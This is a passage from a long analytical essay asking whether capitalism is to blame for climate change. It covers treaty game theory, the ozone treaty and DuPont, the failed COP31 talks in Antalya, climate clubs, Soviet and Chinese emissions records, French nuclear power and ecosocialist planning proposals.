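Barrett concluded that treaties achieve the least when countries would gain the most from cooperating. If cutting emissions costs a country 149 and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, all 150 countries sign because the treaty barely benefits them even with full participation. If one stayed out, the other 149 would gain nothing from cutting and would stop, so no country can free ride. If cutting costs only 4 and each cut is worth 3 to every country, two countries gain enough to cut on their own, and the other 148 benefit without cutting.

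Countries that deal with each other year after year can threaten to punish a cheat by suspending their own cuts, but carrying out the threat hurts them too. Suppose the cheat has to make amends by cutting emissions while the others do not. With two countries, the punisher gets a payoff of 3 that year, compared with 2 if it forgives at once. With five, each of the four punishers gets 3, compared with 11 if they all forgive at once, so the cheat can expect forgiveness.

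A treaty can avoid this problem by requiring smaller cuts. If each of the five had to make only a quarter of the full cut, forgiving would be worth 2.75 and punishing would still be worth 3, so the threat would be believable again. All five could then take part, but each would gain 2.75 instead of 11. The Paris Agreement looks much like this, since nearly every country joined and each chooses its own target.

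Barrett's model treats all countries as identical and assumes that every extra cut in emissions is worth the same. Karp and Simon (2012) relaxed the usual assumptions about costs and found conditions under which many countries would join even when the potential gains were large. They also found that making cuts cheaper can increase membership. Barrett's pessimistic result is therefore a strong reason to worry that climate treaties will fail, but it doesn't prove that they must.

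### Whether capitalism causes the problem

As in the earlier example of thirty countries, the payoffs are the same whoever owns the power stations. The lack of a world government is enough to cause the problem. A world state could solve it, whether socialist or capitalist, but replacing capitalism in every country would still leave nearly 200 governments facing the same problem.

Capitalism, however, can raise or lower the cost of cutting emissions. If factories can move abroad, a country that cuts alone also loses investment, so its cost may rise from 4 to 5 or 6. Competition between firms can lower the cost. If cheaper solar panels and batteries reduce it to 2, each country gains from cutting whatever the others do, and no treaty is necessary.

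Rivalry can be a greater obstacle to emissions cuts than free riding. If cutting costs 2, a country that cuts alone gains 1, but its rival gains 3. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead might therefore refuse to cut. Military competition gives governments a reason to think this way under any economic system. But it can also favor cuts, since a country that fears a naval blockade has good reason to replace imported oil with electricity it generates at home.

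### The science and the producers' resistance

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who found the lead compound added to petrol, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs are chemically stable, so they do not catch fire or poison people, and manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability also lets CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. Each chlorine atom they release can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which screens out radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

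DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they were dangerous, but it argued that no such evidence existed. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but when the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and their customers formed a lobby group to oppose them. DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes soon afterwards. The candidates cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs.

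In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The following year DuPont announced its support for international limits. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. They signed before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

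Even then DuPont opposed a complete ban, as its chief executive told three senators in a letter of 4 March 1988. On 15 March a large NASA-led scientific review reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

People still disagree about why DuPont supported a treaty. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argued that the company saw a chance to make money. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, the original patents had expired, and a ban would create a market for more expensive replacements that DuPont was well placed to supply. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also bind its European competitors. Edward Parson (2003), a historian of the negotiations, gave the science more weight and found little support for the rumour that DuPont already had secret substitutes.

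The timing supports Parson's account, since DuPont's commercial prospects changed little in those twenty days. Maxwell and Briscoe's argument better explains why the company could afford to respond to the evidence. On either account, regulation came before profit. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes when it expected no limits, and it invested heavily in them once that expectation changed.

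### Trade bans and a fund for poorer countries

The United States hardly needed a treaty to make cutting ozone-depleting chemicals worthwhile. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had taken part, the same American cuts would still have been worth about $1.4 trillion to Americans. Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no others did. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

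The protocol dealt with relocation by banning members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined. The ban was later extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could neither buy from the largest producers nor sell to their customers. Members were willing to enforce the ban because it protected their own manufacturers as well as the ozone layer. Barrett regards the trade ban as the crucial difference from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no comparable penalty for staying out.

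China and India still refused to join. They had far fewer refrigerators per person than rich countries, had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay for more expensive chemicals. In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers poorer countries' extra costs of switching chemicals, and both countries joined within two years. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into it. Poorer countries also had about ten more years to comply than rich countries.

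State-owned producers bargained for concessions too. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it finish CFC factories already in its five-year plan. But the treaty shows that military rivals can accept the same costs, since the Soviet Union and the United States still had thousands of nuclear missiles aimed at each other when they joined.

### What the ozone treaty achieved

The original treaty would only have slowed the damage. Members tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996. UNEP estimates that production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 98% since 1990. Every country has ratified the protocol, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, published by the WMO, the UN's weather agency. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen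 roughly a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong polar vortex kept the air over Antarctica cold. A NASA scientist estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

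International scientists assess the ozone layer every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected it to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the WMO. In November 2026, NOAA still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

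The treaty also has a gap in that it exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use to make other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are much higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks and debris from spacecraft could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. Some producers have also broken the rules. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

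Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not harm ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of CO2. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to phase HFCs down. By September 2025, 164 had ratified it, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with the support of chemical companies that had patented replacements. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Guus Velders and colleagues (2007) calculated that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol would cut greenhouse gas emissions by five to six times as much as Kyoto's first targets required.

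### Why fossil fuels are harder

The ozone treaty shows that competing capitalist states can accept the cost of preventing a global danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so for fossil fuels.

| | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies | Thousands of companies and many governments |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within about ten years | Cheap for much electricity and road transport, expensive or unproven for some industry and aviation |
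| Place in the economy | A small part of the chemical industry | About four fifths of the world's energy |
| Cost compared with benefit | Benefits to the United States about 170 times the cost | Depends on the speed of the cuts, and most benefits go to other countries |
| Who sells the replacement | Often the same companies | Mostly other companies |

The difference in national benefits is especially important. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compared the EPA's ozone figures with an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Those figures make the Senate's reluctance to ratify Kyoto easy to understand. But they are badly out of date, because economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage and clean energy has become far cheaper. A country that burns less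 coal also has fewer deaths from air pollution within years.

Countries therefore no longer all face the same prisoner's dilemma over every cut in fossil fuel use. A country may gain from replacing an old coal plant near a city even if no other country acts, but it probably will not gain from paying for cleaner cement on its own, so it still has a reason to wait for others before doing that.

### Whether free riding explains climate policy

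Mildenberger and another political scientist, Michaël Aklin, doubt that free riding explains much of what governments do. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they examined policy data, archives and interviews with officials. They reasoned that if fear of free riders shaped climate policy, governments should match their efforts to those of other countries and do little without a treaty that limits free riding. They found weak evidence for both predictions, and argued that climate policy depends mainly on conflicts within each country over who will pay.

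Several well-known episodes fit their view. Finland and Sweden introduced carbon taxes before the UN climate convention existed. After the United States abandoned Kyoto in 2001, the European Union and Japan still ratified it the next year, and Europe went on to start its emissions permit system. American climate policy has swung back and forth as the White House changed parties, but other countries' emissions have shown no matching swings.

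Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free riding make neither prediction. In the payoff table, A's loss from cutting is 1 whether or not B cuts, so A has no reason to change its policy when B does. The model also allows for some action. If a country's first few cuts cost 2 and are worth 3 to it, it will make them alone and stop when further cuts cost more than they are worth to it. Free riding is therefore consistent with both a modest Swedish tax and Europe's staying in Kyoto after the United States withdrew.

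The reply is correct about the models, but a theory that allows for both modest action and no response to other countries' actions is hard to test. A better test is whether governments make the cuts that would benefit their own citizens, and many do not. The American rollback of car and power plant standards will cause tens of thousands of early deaths at home, which a government that only wanted to leave climate action to other countries would have no reason to accept. Domestic conflict explains such decisions better than free riding does, though free riding better explains why even governments that want strong climate policies stop well short of what the world needs.

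These causes also reinforce each other. Steel companies that want to avoid a carbon price can point out, often correctly, that their foreign competitors pay nothing. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Some senators may have cared about the exemption, while others wanted no treaty at all.

### The failure to agree in Antalya

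The countries in the UN climate convention meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The thirty-first, in the Turkish city of Antalya, was due to end on 20 November 2026 but ran until 22 November, a record. It was the first since 2009 to end without a cover decision, the overall statement of what governments have agreed.

The draft, which the summit's Turkish and Australian hosts called the Antalya Pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that warming would soon exceed it. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, reports that the draft also set a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035 and called for capturing billions of tonnes of CO2. But it did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, which governments had endorsed in Dubai in 2023.

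Accounts differ on who was responsible. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a coalition of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia blocked any wording on fossil fuels and refused to specify that the additional electricity should be clean. More than 130 parties, among them the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and many small island states, then refused to adopt the text. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. They report that more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, and that many were willing to accept the pact despite its weak promises of money.

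The convention has 198 parties, so the two counts cannot both be right if they refer to the same demand, but they may refer to different ones. A government can object to a text that omits fossil fuels without supporting a particular roadmap, and the leaders of a negotiating group do not always speak for every member. One delegate also accused Europe of hypocrisy for buying African gas while asking Africans to give it up. Norway and Canada, both large oil exporters, are open to a similar charge because they supported the wording.

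Neither simple free riding nor private ownership explains the dispute. Saudi Arabia was again protecting its oil sales, and the Saudi and Russian governments control their countries' largest oil companies. Disagreement over money also made a bargain harder. Countries could not agree on a proposed $120 billion target for helping poorer countries adapt to climate change, a sum many times the size of the entire ozone fund.

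Decisions at a COP require consensus, because the parties have never adopted a rule on voting. A few governments can therefore block a statement that most others want. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for all members, if that majority includes most rich countries and most poorer ones. In practice members have usually agreed without a vote, but any member that held out knew the others could outvote it.

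The collapse has strengthened calls for reform, but many developing countries defend consensus because it gives them a veto over rules that richer countries might impose. Voting would probably have produced a stronger text in Antalya, but it would not have made Saudi Arabia pump less oil. Fossil CO2 emissions rose in 2024 and 2025 despite the statement in Dubai.

Governments did adopt decisions on help for workers and for countries struck by climate disasters, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes these as fairly limited or procedural. Outside the formal negotiations, growing coalitions backed plans to move away from fossil fuels, and about 80 countries signed the pledge to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35%. That target is demanding, since the share is now a little over a fifth. But a country could meet it with coal power, and would face no penalty for missing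 it.

### Climate clubs

Coalitions of willing countries would achieve more if they penalized countries that stayed out. In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would all charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In the game with five countries, the third country stays out because its payoff is 6 outside the treaty and 5 inside. A tariff that reduced its outside payoff by more than 1 would make joining worthwhile. The fourth and fifth countries would then face the same choice.

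Nordhaus simulated such a club with 15 regions of the world. Hardly any region joined without a tariff. When the carbon price was $25 per tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to get nearly all of them to join. At $100 per tonne, many stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because paying it cost them less than cutting their emissions. Clubs are therefore easiest to form around carbon prices that are too low to meet the climate targets.

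The public may be more willing to support this kind of pressure than governments assume. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) found in surveys that few people wanted their country to cut emissions less because other countries did, but many favoured using trade or public criticism against countries that polluted heavily.

The main danger is retaliation. In 2012 the EU began requiring foreign airlines to hold permits for all the emissions from their flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, Congress authorised the US government to forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights by the end of the year. The EU's charge on imported steel and cement is more modest than Nordhaus's tariff because it only makes importers pay roughly what European producers pay, but developing countries still attacked it in Antalya.

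A club also needs members whose markets are too large for others to give up. In 1987 the United States and Western Europe made most of the world's CFCs and bought many of the products that contained them. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so an effective climate club would probably have to include the EU and China, which together emit almost two fifths of the world's fossil CO2. Both have permit systems, but a Chinese permit costs a small fraction of what a European one does, and the members would first have to agree on a common price.

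## Whether planned or publicly owned economies do better

No effective climate club could leave out China, where the state owns most of the large power companies and banks. If public owners cut emissions faster than private ones, that would support the comparison premise, which is that another economic system, achievable in time, would do better. Without that premise, the failures of capitalist countries may show only that cutting emissions is hard under any economic system.

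Public ownership has a clear advantage in theory. The owner of the polluting plant in the earlier example bought no filter because other people suffered the damage. A government that owned the plant and the nearby farms and hospitals would bear the damage itself, so it would gain by buying the filter. It could also build wind farms whose returns are too low for private investors, and close coal plants without worrying that investors would leave. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had these powers for at least forty years.

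### Energy and emissions in the Soviet bloc

In 1985 the Soviet Union used twice as much energy per unit of output as Western Europe, and 30% more than the United States, according to Bashmakov and Chupyatov (1991), in *Energy Conservation*. Official figures showed energy use per unit of output falling 10% over the previous decade, but corrected for inflation they show it rising 14%. Such comparisons are rough, because Soviet officials set prices and nobody knows exactly what the country's output was worth.

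Little of this energy went into making people comfortable. *The efficiency of energy use in the USSR* (Cooper and Schipper, 1992) found that the Soviet Union made more steel and cement per person than most Western countries, while its citizens had smaller homes and far fewer cars. A chapter published by the United Nations University reports that Eastern Europe produced 66 kg of steel per $1,000 of output in 1985, compared with 34 kg in the European Community.

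Gingrich, Kušková and Steinberger (2010), in *Long-term changes in CO2 emissions in Austria and Czechoslovakia*, compared two neighbours that had belonged to the same empire until 1918. The last row of the table shows their emissions figures divided by their output figures.

| | Czechoslovakia | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 per person before the First World War | 3.5 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes |
| CO2 per person in the 1980s | Almost 18 tonnes | About 8 tonnes |
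| CO2 per person in 2000 | About 12 tonnes | About 8 tonnes |
| Output per person in 2000, in 1990 dollars | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| CO2 per dollar of output in 2000 | 1.3 kg | 0.4 kg |

Czechoslovakia had large coal deposits and Austria had few, which explains part of the gap. Austria also nationalised its iron and steel industry after the Second World War, so the comparison is better evidence against central planning than against public ownership.

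In *East versus West*, Nielsen, Warde and Kander (2018) found that the gap in energy use between Eastern and Western Europe opened in the 1950s. They attribute it mainly to inefficient power stations and the growth of heavy industry rather than general wastefulness. Planners had chosen heavy industry, and factory managers had little reason to economise on the power it used. A manager whose bonus depended on tonnes of pipe produced would have lost money by making the pipe thinner to save steel.

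### The Aral Sea

The Soviet government also diverted the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, to irrigate cotton and other crops. An official said the water should "serve the interests of socialism", according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*. The rivers brought the lake about 56 cubic kilometres of water a year before 1960, but only about 5 in the early 1980s, according to Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea*. The geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* that the lake's surface had dropped by nearly 13 metres by 1987. The port of Muynak was already 40 kilometres from the shore in 1980.

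The same state owned the cotton farms and the fishing fleet, so in theory it had reason to weigh one against the other. But officials had to meet cotton targets, and the people who lost their fishery could not vote them out. Putting the industry that causes harm and the industry that suffers it under one owner helps only if someone with authority takes the harm into account.

The Aral Sea kept shrinking after the Soviet Union broke up. By 2014 it had 10% of its 1960 area and 4% of its 1960 volume, according to *The Aral Sea*. This is weak evidence about capitalism, since Uzbekistan, which takes much of the water, kept compulsory cotton quotas for almost thirty years after independence.

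### The fall in emissions after 1990

The Soviet Union emitted 3.6 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1990, or 17.6% of the world total. By 2015 the fifteen countries that replaced it emitted 2.2 billion tonnes, or 6.8%, according to INFORMS, an American association of operations researchers. Most of the fall came early, and much of it was due to economic collapse. *Drivers of CO2 emissions in the former Soviet Union* (Brizga, Feng and Hubacek, 2013) found that falling incomes were a main cause of lower emissions during recessions. The University of Copenhagen's *Soviet collapse saved the atmosphere from 7 billion tonnes of CO2* (2019) reports that lower meat consumption and carbon uptake by plants and soils on abandoned farmland also cut net greenhouse gas emissions by at least 7.6 billion tonnes over two decades.

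Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, so nobody would choose to cut emissions through a collapse like the Soviet Union's. Yet emissions across the former Soviet Union fell by only 35% in the two decades to 2010, an average of about 2.1% a year, which is slower than UNEP's path to below 2°C.

Czechoslovakia gives better evidence of how much energy central planning had wasted. Its two successor countries did not regain 1989 levels of output until 2000, when they emitted about a third less CO2 per person than Czechoslovakia had at its peak in the 1980s. Recession therefore cannot explain the whole fall. The two countries had also closed or modernised heavy industry and burned less coal.

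### Whether democratic control would change the result

Ecosocialists, who want social ownership and democratic planning of production for ecological safety, reply that they are not proposing the Soviet system. Soviet leaders pursued output targets and an arms race, and punished people who objected. Smith (2013), in *Capitalism and the destruction of life on earth*, calls instead for an economy that is mostly publicly owned and mostly planned, with "bottom-up democratic management". New Labor Forum (2020) reports that Naomi Klein has called for "a new form of democratic eco-socialism".

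There is some evidence that democracy affects emissions. *Environmental Challenges and Political Regime Transition* covers 153 countries from 1970 to 2015. After allowing for economic conditions, it finds that leaving communism reduced CO2 emissions only where it brought democracy, and that emissions rose where autocrats strengthened their control. But many of the new democracies also joined the European Union and had to adopt its environmental rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from democracy itself.

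The reply is fair but limited. Soviet pollution is poor evidence about democratic ecosocialism, just as emissions in countries without carbon taxes are poor evidence about carbon taxes. But no country has run the economy that ecosocialists describe, so they cannot cite its success either. If they compare real capitalism with an ideal alternative, their opponents can compare real socialism with an ideal capitalism in which every government charges polluters for the full damage they cause. Both ideals would protect the climate because each assumes away the political obstacles that have prevented this in practice.

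Parts of the proposal can be tested, however. Nebraska is the only American state where public bodies and cooperatives supply electricity to every household, and residents elect the boards of its largest utilities. Coal still provides nearly half of its power, more than twice the national share. In 2022 Omaha's elected utility board postponed the end of coal burning at a plant in the city because it feared shortages. In 1989, voters in Sacramento, California, closed their public utility's nuclear reactor. Voters who control a utility may care about more than profit, but their desire for low bills and reliable supply can also delay emissions cuts.

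### France's nuclear programme

Public ownership inside a capitalist country has a better record in electricity. In March 1974, a few months after oil prices quadrupled, the French government decided that the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), would order thirteen large nuclear reactors within two years. EDF later ordered dozens more.

| Year | Nuclear share of French electricity |
|---|---|
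| 1974 | 8% |
| 1980 | 24% |
| 1985 | 65% |
| 1990 | 75% |
| 2005 | 78% |
| 2024 | 67% |

France's fossil CO2 emissions fell by about a quarter between 1979 and 1988, or a little over 3% a year, although the government was trying to replace imported oil, not protect the climate. That rate is faster than UNEP's looser path requires of the world but well short of the stricter one. France's national audit office calculated in 2012 that the country's 58 reactors had cost €96 billion to build at 2010 prices, including interest during construction, or about €1,500 per kilowatt of capacity.

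EDF could borrow cheaply with government backing, and it ordered long series of nearly identical reactors. It had a monopoly, so its customers repaid the cost whatever happened to market prices. Private American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, many because demand grew more slowly than expected while interest rates and construction costs rose.

But public ownership alone did not ensure that reactors were built quickly. Britain's state utility began building its Dungeness B reactors in 1965, and they first supplied power in 1983. The French state still owned most of EDF when the company started a new reactor at Flamanville in 2007. EDF planned to finish in five years for €3.3 billion, but took seventeen years and spent about four times as much, even before interest. France had lost much of its experience building reactors by then, and the design was new.

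The programme is also weak evidence for democratic planning, because the government announced it without a vote in parliament and the police put down large protests. France remained mainly capitalist, and private companies built many of the components. France's experience suggests that a state can change its power system within fifteen years, without taking over the rest of the economy, if it controls the utility and has a technology ready.

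### State-owned oil companies

Governments have mostly used public ownership of oil and gas companies to extract fossil fuels. According to figures the IEA published in 2023, state companies produce more than half of the world's oil and gas and hold an even larger share of its reserves, while the large private companies that campaigners usually blame, such as ExxonMobil and Shell, produce less than 13%. In *We Must Abolish Capitalism*, Jaccard (2020) asks why governments nationalised so much of the industry long ago and kept producing oil and gas if capitalism is to blame for fossil fuels.

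A private oil company has to persuade a government to protect its assets, but a government that owns the company already wants to protect them, largely because of the revenue they bring in. Saudi Arabia gets more than half of its budget from oil. Nationalising an oil company therefore removes a corporate lobbyist but may give the finance ministry the same interests.

Democratic governments face this temptation too. Norway owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor. In February 2025 Equinor halved its planned spending on renewable energy and other low-carbon projects for the next two years and raised its target for oil and gas output, much as BP did the same month.

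A state company can also move away from fossil fuels. Denmark's majority state-owned energy company, now called Ørsted, got about 85% of its heat and power from fossil fuels in the late 2000s and about 85% from renewable sources by 2019. By then it had also sold its oil and gas fields. But Denmark's oil and gas production was declining, and subsidies made offshore wind attractive. Both companies did what was profitable, and both had private shareholders as well, so we can't tell from either how a company would behave if its government ordered it to ignore profit.

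### China's clean industries and coal plants

China is the largest test of state direction. In 2024 it installed 278 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, about three fifths of the world total and more than the United States had installed in its history. It has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of solar panel manufacturing. Nearly half of the new cars sold in China that year were electric or plug-in hybrids, accounting for almost two thirds of such sales worldwide.

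The government chose these industries years before they were profitable. It guaranteed prices for wind and solar power, state banks lent to manufacturers, and local governments offered cheap land and tax relief. Scott Kennedy, a researcher at an American think tank, estimated that support for electric cars alone totaled $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, most of it in tax exemptions and subsidies for buyers.

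Private companies nevertheless make most of the solar panels and many of the cars, and they compete so hard that few make a profit. By 2024 China's factories could make roughly twice as many panels as the world was installing. LONGi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and five leading companies cut their combined workforce by almost a third. Chinese officials call this destructive competition "involution", and in 2025 they began a campaign to restrain it. Buyers in Pakistan and elsewhere got cheap panels, while shareholders, laid-off workers, banks and local governments bore the losses.

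This partly supports Christophers, since the firms that made solar power cheap have kept little of the benefit. It also complicates the profit premise, because companies that lose money should eventually stop producing but can continue for longer when a bank or a mayor wants to keep the factory open.

The same tolerance for low returns has helped coal. In 2024 China began building about 95 GW of coal plants, the most in any year since 2015, although its existing plants ran only about half the time. Power shortages in 2021 and 2022 had frightened officials, provinces wanted the investment, and mining companies built plants to secure customers for their coal. Since 2024 the government has also paid coal plants for being available, whether or not they run. New plants need not raise emissions if they run mostly when wind and solar output is low, and fossil-fuelled generation fell by about 1%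 in 2025. But the plants' owners, most of them state companies, will have reason to resist closing them.

China has about 17% of the world's people and produces 32% of its fossil CO2 emissions. In *Climate Change and Economic System Change*, the American economist Robin Hahnel (2025) rejects the idea that China is the main problem, because in 2015 it emitted 7.7 tonnes per person and the United States emitted 16.1. This is a good argument about fairness, but it does not show that China's economic system is cleaner. China now emits nearly 9 tonnes per person, well above the European Union's level, and its emissions are projected to fall 0.9% this year, a third of the yearly rate on UNEP's looser path.

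Whether China counts for or against capitalism depends on how one classifies its economy. By official estimates, private firms produce about three fifths of its output. On Venkatesh's definition, that probably makes China predominantly capitalist, with an unusually powerful state. Defenders of capitalism can credit the falling prices to private competition, and its critics can credit the patient lending and the guaranteed market to the state. Probably neither would have been enough alone. China is therefore good evidence that a government needs more than a carbon price to build clean industries quickly, but not that it has to abolish private firms. Its coal plants show that a state that controls banks and power companies may still use them to build coal power alongside clean energy.

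### How democratic planning would work

Ecosocialists disagree about how people would plan an economy without private owners. Hahnel's model, which he calls a participatory economy, is one of the most detailed. Workers' councils run the workplaces, consumers form their own councils, and both submit proposals for the coming year. A coordinating board announces the estimated social cost of every good and revises these estimates until the proposals are consistent.

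The plan sets a separate charge for pollution. Suppose the board first estimates that each tonne of a smog-causing pollutant does 20 credits of damage. At that charge, factories ask to emit 100 tonnes, but the residents who breathe the smog and receive the charge as compensation agree to only 60. When the board raises the charge to 30 credits, the factories ask for 80 tonnes and the residents agree, so the plan allows that amount. The factories pay 2,400 credits, which go to the residents. Hahnel says this procedure gives victims a reason to report the damage truthfully, because overstating it would cost them compensation and understating it would leave them with more smog than the payment is worth.

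He concedes that it would not work for greenhouse gases, because most of their victims are not born yet. For these he proposes a long-term plan. Councils and an environment ministry would estimate the costs and benefits of protecting nature, an agency would calculate how much to invest, and the public or its representatives would vote on the result. A rule would also limit how far consumption could differ from one year to the next. With a limit of 5%, the rule is:

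*c*(*t* + 1) < 1.05 × *c*(*t*) and *c*(*t*) < 1.05 × *c*(*t* + 1)

where *c*(*t*) is total consumption in year *t*. People who choose a strict limit because they fear being worse off than their successors would then also protect their successors from being much worse off than them. But the formula compares only neighbouring years. Consumption could fall by 4% every year without breaking the rule, and after 25 years it would be down by almost two thirds. The interests of people in 2100 would still depend on the generosity of today's voters.

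The oldest objection to planning is that planners cannot calculate how best to use resources. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without markets for machines and materials, planners could not tell the cheapest way to make something. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that much of the necessary knowledge is local and fleeting, such as a foreman's knowledge that a furnace is about to fail or a shopkeeper's knowledge of what customers have stopped buying. Prices pass on the effects of such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. The economist Alec Nove (1983) noted that the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, while its plans contained about 48,000 items.

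Faster computers help planners with the arithmetic but not with finding out what people know. Hahnel would have the councils reveal this knowledge through their proposals, which would generate something like prices. Some socialists remain unconvinced. John Willoughby, in a paper for *Political Economy of the Environment*, a 2025 conference session of the Union for Radical Political Economics, argued that market prices provide important signals and that the idea of a democratic popular plan greatly oversimplifies economic life.

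The objection matters less for much of the energy transition. A government can decide where to build power lines without planning 12 million products, and EDF's managers did not need shopkeepers' knowledge. The objection matters more for steel, chemicals and farming, where thousands of businesses would have to find different ways to cut emissions.

Planners also have to give people a reason to carry out the plan. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist firms expected the state to rescue them if they lost money, so they had little reason to control costs. Democratic ownership could make rescues more likely, because the workers at a failing cement works and their neighbours would have votes. Democratic ownership would still not stop countries from free riding on each other's emissions cuts.

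### Whether there is time to replace capitalism

Jaccard argues that even a better system would arrive too late. Changing the whole economy within a few decades, he says, would require majorities in most countries to give up capitalism for an alternative that Klein never clearly names in the book he criticises. In his view, governments can already close coal plants and replace petrol cars. He cites California, Scandinavia and the Canadian province of Ontario, which cut emissions from electricity generation by 85% in a decade by replacing its coal power. Ontario's example supports his claim that nobody has to abolish capitalism first, but it also supports the case for more public ownership, because a company owned by the province ran the coal plants.

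Some harsh critics of capitalism agree with him about the timing. Hahnel's paper comes from the American Economic Association's annual conference in January 2025. It has no byline, but it refers to Hahnel's books as the author's own, and the economist Michael Roberts (2025), in *ASSA 2025 part two*, quotes its conclusion as his. Hahnel blames "global neoliberal capitalism" for climate change and thinks a well-designed ecosocialist economy could protect the environment indefinitely. But he denies that replacing capitalism is the solution, because catastrophe may be only a decade away and a new system is further off in nearly every country. He wants socialists to work now for fair national limits on emissions, international trade in emissions credits and large public investment. He thinks telling campaigners that their efforts are useless under capitalism would weaken the campaigns and discredit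 socialism.

Roberts replies that preventing disaster may require replacing capitalism. Reformers have had more than three decades since governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and fossil CO2 emissions have risen about 70% in that time. The companies that defeated modest carbon prices are unlikely to accept higher ones.

The past is an imperfect guide because solar panels, batteries and electric cars were expensive for most of that time. The reply also doesn't address opposition from owners. If they are powerful enough to defeat a carbon tax that takes part of their profits, they will fight harder against a government that proposes to take their companies. Changing economic systems also disrupts production, even when most people want the change. The Czechs and Slovaks needed about a decade to regain their former output, even though they were adopting a system that their neighbours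 already used.

Invented numbers can show how the disagreement depends on a campaign's chance of replacing capitalism in time and its effect on reform. Suppose reform under capitalism has a 30% chance of limiting warming to 2°C, ecosocialism would have a 60% chance if it arrived in time, and a campaign to replace capitalism would lower reform's chance to 25% by diverting effort. The campaign would then improve the odds only if its own chance of succeeding in time were above one in seven. But if it frightened governments into stronger reforms and raised reform's chance to 35%, it would be worthwhile even if it never replaced capitalism. Bismarck, for example, introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883 partly to draw them away from the socialists. Hahnel expects a campaign to weaken reform where activists stand aside from it, so he urges them to join reform efforts while continuing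 to argue for socialism.

The timing argument is very strong for emissions cuts that have to happen by 2035. It is weaker for work in the second half of the century, because there would be time to build different institutions to do it. That work may include cleaning up the last polluting industries and paying to remove hundreds of billions of tonnes of CO2 from the air.

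## The abolition of British slavery

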